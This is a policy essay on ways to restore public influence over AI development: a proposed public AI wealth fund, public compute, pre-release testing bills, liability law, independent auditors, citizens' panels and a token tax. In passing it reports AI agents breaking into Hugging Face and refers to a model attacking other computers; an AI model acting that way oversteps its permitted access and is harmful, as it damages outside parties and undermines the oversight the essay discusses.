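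Serious faults can go uncorrected for years in systems that experts consider sound. For about two decades, American laboratories used formulas that adjusted estimates of kidney function upwards for Black patients. As a result, some Black patients joined the transplant waiting list later than white patients with the same test results. In 2022 the national transplant network barred hospitals from using these formulas for its list, and then told them to correct patients' waiting times. By spring 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had received credit for extra waiting time, about two years on average.

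Doctors, researchers and medical students brought about this change, and no election was decided on the issue. A court stopped Robodebt after voters had re-elected the government that ran it. Concern for results therefore supports having somebody who can correct a system, but that could be a regulator, a court or a professional body. Regulators and courts can fail too, which is the reason to involve voters. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper defended democracy mainly as a way to remove bad rulers without bloodshed. On his view, voters need not be good at designing waiting lists, as long as they can dismiss officials who leave bad ones in place.

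People may be able to stop a system without being able to correct it. Amodei said in September 2026 that a mandatory "kill switch" for risky AI "could be a good idea", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. A switch would be useful against a model that was attacking other computers. But switching off the system in the hospitals would leave surgeons with no list at all, and a minister who knew that would hardly ever do it.

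Reversibility also bears on whether to build the most powerful systems at all. If people could not undo the results, voters would need to have influence before a company built the systems, as *Obsolete* argues. But delay can do permanent harm too. Amodei opposes a complete ban partly because people would never get the medical cures that AI might provide, and a patient who dies waiting cannot benefit from a cure that arrives later. Someone who judges only by results has to compare these two kinds of permanent loss, and nobody has reliable estimates of either.

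## Proposals for restoring public influence

The best way to give the public more influence over AI depends on where that influence is weak. If voters have no say over who owns AI companies, they need a different remedy than if their representatives cannot tell whether a model is safe. American politicians and researchers proposed remedies for both problems in 2026, but by early December Congress had passed none of them.

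### Public stakes in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious ownership plan in June 2026. Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would have to give half their stock to a public fund, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% of its value each year.

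A share normally gives its owner part of the profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two. Suppose a founder owns ten shares with ten votes each, other investors own 90 shares with one vote each, and every share earns the same profit. The founder gets a tenth of the profits but has 100 of the 190 votes. A public fund could get half of the profits in several ways. If it bought 50 of the investors' shares, for example, it would have only 50 votes, and the founder would still have a majority.

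| What the fund receives | Share of profits paid out | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shares without votes | 50% | 0% |
| 50 ordinary shares | 50% | 26% |
| Half of every owner's shares, with all their votes | 50% | 50% |

With either of the first two arrangements, the founder could still outvote everyone else. The US government accepted a similar position when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. That year it also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto some plant closures and other decisions but gives the government no share of the profits.

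Sanders's bill would take half of every owner's shares, and the fund would vote them. At Meta and Alphabet, however, the founders' shares normally lose their extra votes when transferred. If that happened in the example, the fund would have only 34% of the votes.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could come from one party. The commissioners would choose people to represent the fund on each company's board, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan. These representatives could give the public some influence over prices and access to models, which safety laws rarely cover.

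But the fund would give the government a reason to protect the companies' profits. If a strict safety law cut their value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and the annual payment would fall by about $100 per person. The commissioners would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and many voters might prefer the money to the added safety. Alaskans have defended the payments from their state's oil fund, which came to $1,000 each in 2025. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed letting the state spend some of the fund's earnings on public services.

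The payments could also reduce the fund's control. OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money in June 2026, as TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* notes, so they had no profits to share. A fund that sold 5% of its shares each year to pay citizens would go from owning 50% of a company to about 30% in ten years. The first payments, of just over $1,000 per person, would use nearly all the money from that year's sale, leaving little for the health care and housing that Sanders also wants to fund.

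According to TAG24, the bill has virtually no chance of passing. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that milder versions have more support, including from some White House officials and OpenAI, which proposed a public wealth fund in April. OpenAI wants every citizen to have a stake in "AI-driven economic growth", but that would not in itself give them a vote on what OpenAI does.

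Small stakes give a government little control over a company, even when they carry votes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund may own no more than 10% of a listed company. In November 2025 it voted against a huge pay package for Elon Musk at Tesla, which passed with more than 75% of the vote.

### Publicly owned compute

A government can also build its own data centres, which would make it less dependent on a few suppliers. Britain opened a public supercomputer for AI research in Bristol in 2025, with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. In the same year Swiss public institutions used a national supercomputer to train Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. Public bodies can therefore build useful models without a private developer.

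The British and Swiss public projects are far from matching the largest companies. Musk's xAI had about 200,000 chips at one site in 2025, and Apertus was well behind the best commercial models. The British and Swiss computers also run on Nvidia chips, so public ownership did not end dependence on that company.

Public compute could help in cases like the hospital system that nobody could replace. An agency that sorts letters or schedules operations may not need a frontier model, and a ministry with a public alternative can refuse a supplier's terms. Independent researchers could use the machines to test private models they can download. But public compute would not give voters control over what OpenAI trains, and scientists or officials would probably decide who could use the machines.

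### Bills to test models before release

Congress would need to pass a law to control what private developers release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that were under discussion on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | What a release would require | Status |
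|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meeting federal safety standards | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval | Introduced by a Democratic senator |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards | Revised by its Democratic sponsor, without her earlier Republican partner |

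The bills differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, a developer could not release a model until the government approved it. Under FRONTIER, the government would have to step in to stop a release, so a regulator afraid of the industry could let the release go ahead by doing nothing.

American drug law shows why it matters whether a product is allowed or blocked when officials don't act. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that later proved to cause severe birth defects. The application would have taken effect automatically after 60 days, but Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing it, kept asking for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60-day period. A less persistent official could have let the drug through by doing nothing. Requiring approval has a drawback too, because patients may wait years for drugs that turn out to be safe.

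SAFE would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to keep overseeing AI research. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would take effect in December 2028. Emergency powers to stop a model would take effect almost at once, though they would belong to the commerce secretary, whom the president appoints.

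Senators from both parties had tried to write a bill before the election. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a plan that would have let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The plan would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

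The three December bills are more favorable to state laws, which suggests that the election or the summer's hacking incidents changed what politicians were willing to propose. The bills have not yet changed what companies must do. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027.

President Trump has threatened to veto AI bills he disagrees with, and Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Given the majorities that Lau and colleagues report, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That much Republican support is difficult to win but not unprecedented. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In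 The New Congress* (2026). A law that restricts the models themselves might get much less support.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law lets people act without waiting for a regulator. Someone harmed by a defective product can sue the manufacturer, sometimes without proving that it was careless. AI companies can argue that these rules do not apply to them because software is a service or a form of speech. Courts have not settled the question, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide.

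A bill by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would classify AI systems as products. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*, in The Business Times, listed the bill among proposals it suggested the new Congress could build on after the November election. Durbin retires in January 2027, so another Democrat will have to take up the bill. SAFE would go further in one respect by making developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

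Liability can make a company take precautions that it would otherwise skip. Suppose an accident would cost other people $1 billion, and a $5 million test would reduce the chance of it by two percentage points. The test would prevent $20 million of harm on average. A company would have a financial reason to run the test if it had to pay for accidents in full, but not if it never had to pay for them.

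But a company cannot pay more than it has. If it had only $200 million, the test would save it $4 million on average, less than the test costs. Liability therefore gives weak protection against disasters that would bankrupt the developer. It works better for common harms, and in the United States it gives some influence to jurors, who are ordinary citizens.

### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

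Legislators and courts both need someone who can find out what a model does. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that this is getting harder as models become more powerful. Her institute wants audits for all frontier developers.

Under the White House Accord, each company chooses its own auditor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. A federal agency supervises that organisation, but Austin points out that no such agency supervises the AI body.

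Auditors who depend on a company for work have a reason to please it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit. The factories then reduced their pollution.

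The experiment, published in 2013, suggests that who appoints and pays an auditor can matter as much as what the law tells the auditor to check. An AI law could charge developers a fee and let a regulator assign the auditors, without requiring the government to employ them all. But measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous, so honest auditors might still miss serious problems.

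SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The US nuclear regulator already stations inspectors at power plants, where they can look at equipment and talk to staff every day. It also limits how long they stay at one plant, because inspectors may become too friendly with the staff. AI evaluators would also be tempted by the much higher salaries that the companies they inspect could offer them.

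Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate's commerce committee in the new Congress, has released a framework that combines testing by government and outside experts with independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers would also have to disclose serious safety risks. Without that requirement, evaluators could find risks that voters and most legislators never hear about.

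### The Democracy Levels

Experts who can establish what a model does have no special authority to decide what it should do. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that companies and governments should hand some of these decisions to representative groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot. Their framework rates how much power an organisation has given up. The table applies it to a company that needs rules on how its AI may try to persuade people.

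| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes the rules alone. |
| L1 | Citizens make recommendations, and the company uses them as it likes. |
| L2 | Citizens write the rules, which take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them through a procedure it set in advance. |
| L3 | The citizens' rules are binding if they are lawful and technically possible. |
| L4 | A binding process also starts automatically, for example whenever the company is about to release a new model. |
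| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place, and they check one another's power. |

At L1 the company can quietly ignore citizens, while at L2 it can overrule them only openly. At L3 it can no longer overrule them, but it can still avoid a subject by never asking about it, which is the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described, and at L4 it can't do that either. An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions, so it might let citizens write its rules on persuasion but still set its prices alone.

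A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Ovadya and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind the company. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board's general policy advice is only at L1. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticised the company for acting hastily.

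The framework also rates the quality of the process, including whether participants represent the population and have good information, because binding a company to a badly informed decision could be worse than leaving the decision to the company.

### Citizens' panels on AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles for an AI model. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the statements and used them to train a small research model. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own principles. In Anthropic's tests, the model was less biased than one trained on the company's principles and about as good at language and mathematics.

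Anthropic later used one of the public's principles, on making answers accessible to people with disabilities, to train a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues rate the experiment as a move from L0 to L1. It would have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for how it would edit the principles and why it could reject them.

Later exercises also left the final decision to the company or government that organised them. Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2024 Belgium invited 60 people chosen by lot to advise on the European Union's AI policy. In 2025 OpenAI compared its rules for its models with the views of about 1,000 people and changed some of the rules.

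Participants can still influence an organisation that is free to ignore them, but a promise to listen may not last. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 French citizens "without filter", but later rejected or weakened many of them. Ireland had more success by combining an assembly with a vote. In 2017 its citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. A parliament has the authority to carry out the result of such a process, so it could do the same with a question about AI, such as whether schools may use AI to grade exams.

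### AI and ballot initiatives

Citizens in some places can also put a law on the ballot themselves, as many did with data centres in 2026. The political scientist David Altman (2026) warns in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI may overwhelm this system. Campaigners used to need lawyers to draft a proposal and large organisations to collect signatures. AI can now write the draft, find likely supporters and send each voter a different argument. It can also run thousands of fake accounts that make a proposal look popular.

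Cheaper campaigns could help ordinary residents as well as wealthy groups. But if voters faced dozens of ballot measures at once, they would have less time to study each one, and the groups best able to imitate public support would have an advantage. Ballot measures, which gave voters their clearest victories over data centres, could then become a poor guide to what voters want.

His main example is an imaginary referendum in 2029. He also discusses rushed votes in Hungary and Qatar, but governments organised both, so they are weak evidence about campaigns that citizens start. Such campaigns also face practical barriers. In California, an initiative proposing a new law needs more than 540,000 valid signatures, and people still have to sign on paper.

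David Altman proposes labels on AI-generated political material, penalties for fake campaigns and a waiting period between when a measure qualifies for the ballot and when people vote on it. The delay would give opponents time to reply. But campaigners could keep sending messages until election day, so it would work best alongside limits on fake accounts.

### A tax on tokens

If AI replaced many workers, governments would lose much of the tax revenue that gives them a reason to look after their citizens. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on a tax on the tokens that AI models process. At a rate of 10%, the provider would owe 10 cents in tax on tokens that cost a customer $1. The money would go to the country where the customer used the model, even if the provider and its data centres were elsewhere.

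Companies could cheat by underreporting tokens, so the cloud provider running the model would check the count against its own records. If that failed, the company would pay a standard amount based on average use. Norway has long taxed oil in a similar way, using a standard price that companies cannot lower by selling cheaply to their own subsidiaries. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers.

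Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods are not yet reliable. A company such as Google, which develops models and owns the cloud, would also be checking itself. Firms that ran a free model on their own computers might avoid the tax entirely.

The token tax would apply only to final customers, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI would pay nothing on the tokens it used, so the tax would give it little reason to keep the clerks. The revenue would also be small for a long time. To replace the $3.3 trillion that the US government collects from taxes on work, a 10% tax would need $33 trillion in token sales, about as much as the American economy produces in a year.

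Small countries might struggle to keep such a tax. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries could act together, since the United States would find it harder to punish all of them.

The tax's effect on citizens' influence depends partly on who pays it. If companies passed it on in their prices, the government's revenue would still depend on people being able to afford AI services. People who saw the tax on their bills might also watch how officials spent it, as the Indonesian villagers did in Paler's experiment. A tax on a few AI companies' profits would be more like oil revenue and would leave the government dependent on those companies.

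Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, paid for by taxes on AI use and on large companies' excess profits, that would help workers change jobs, according to The Business Times. The fund would give workers a programme to defend, much as Social Security did for older Americans. A government could limit its dependence on AI companies by saving most of the revenue, as Norway does with its oil money, and paying for schools and hospitals from ordinary taxes. Voters would then have to accept those taxes while the savings grew.
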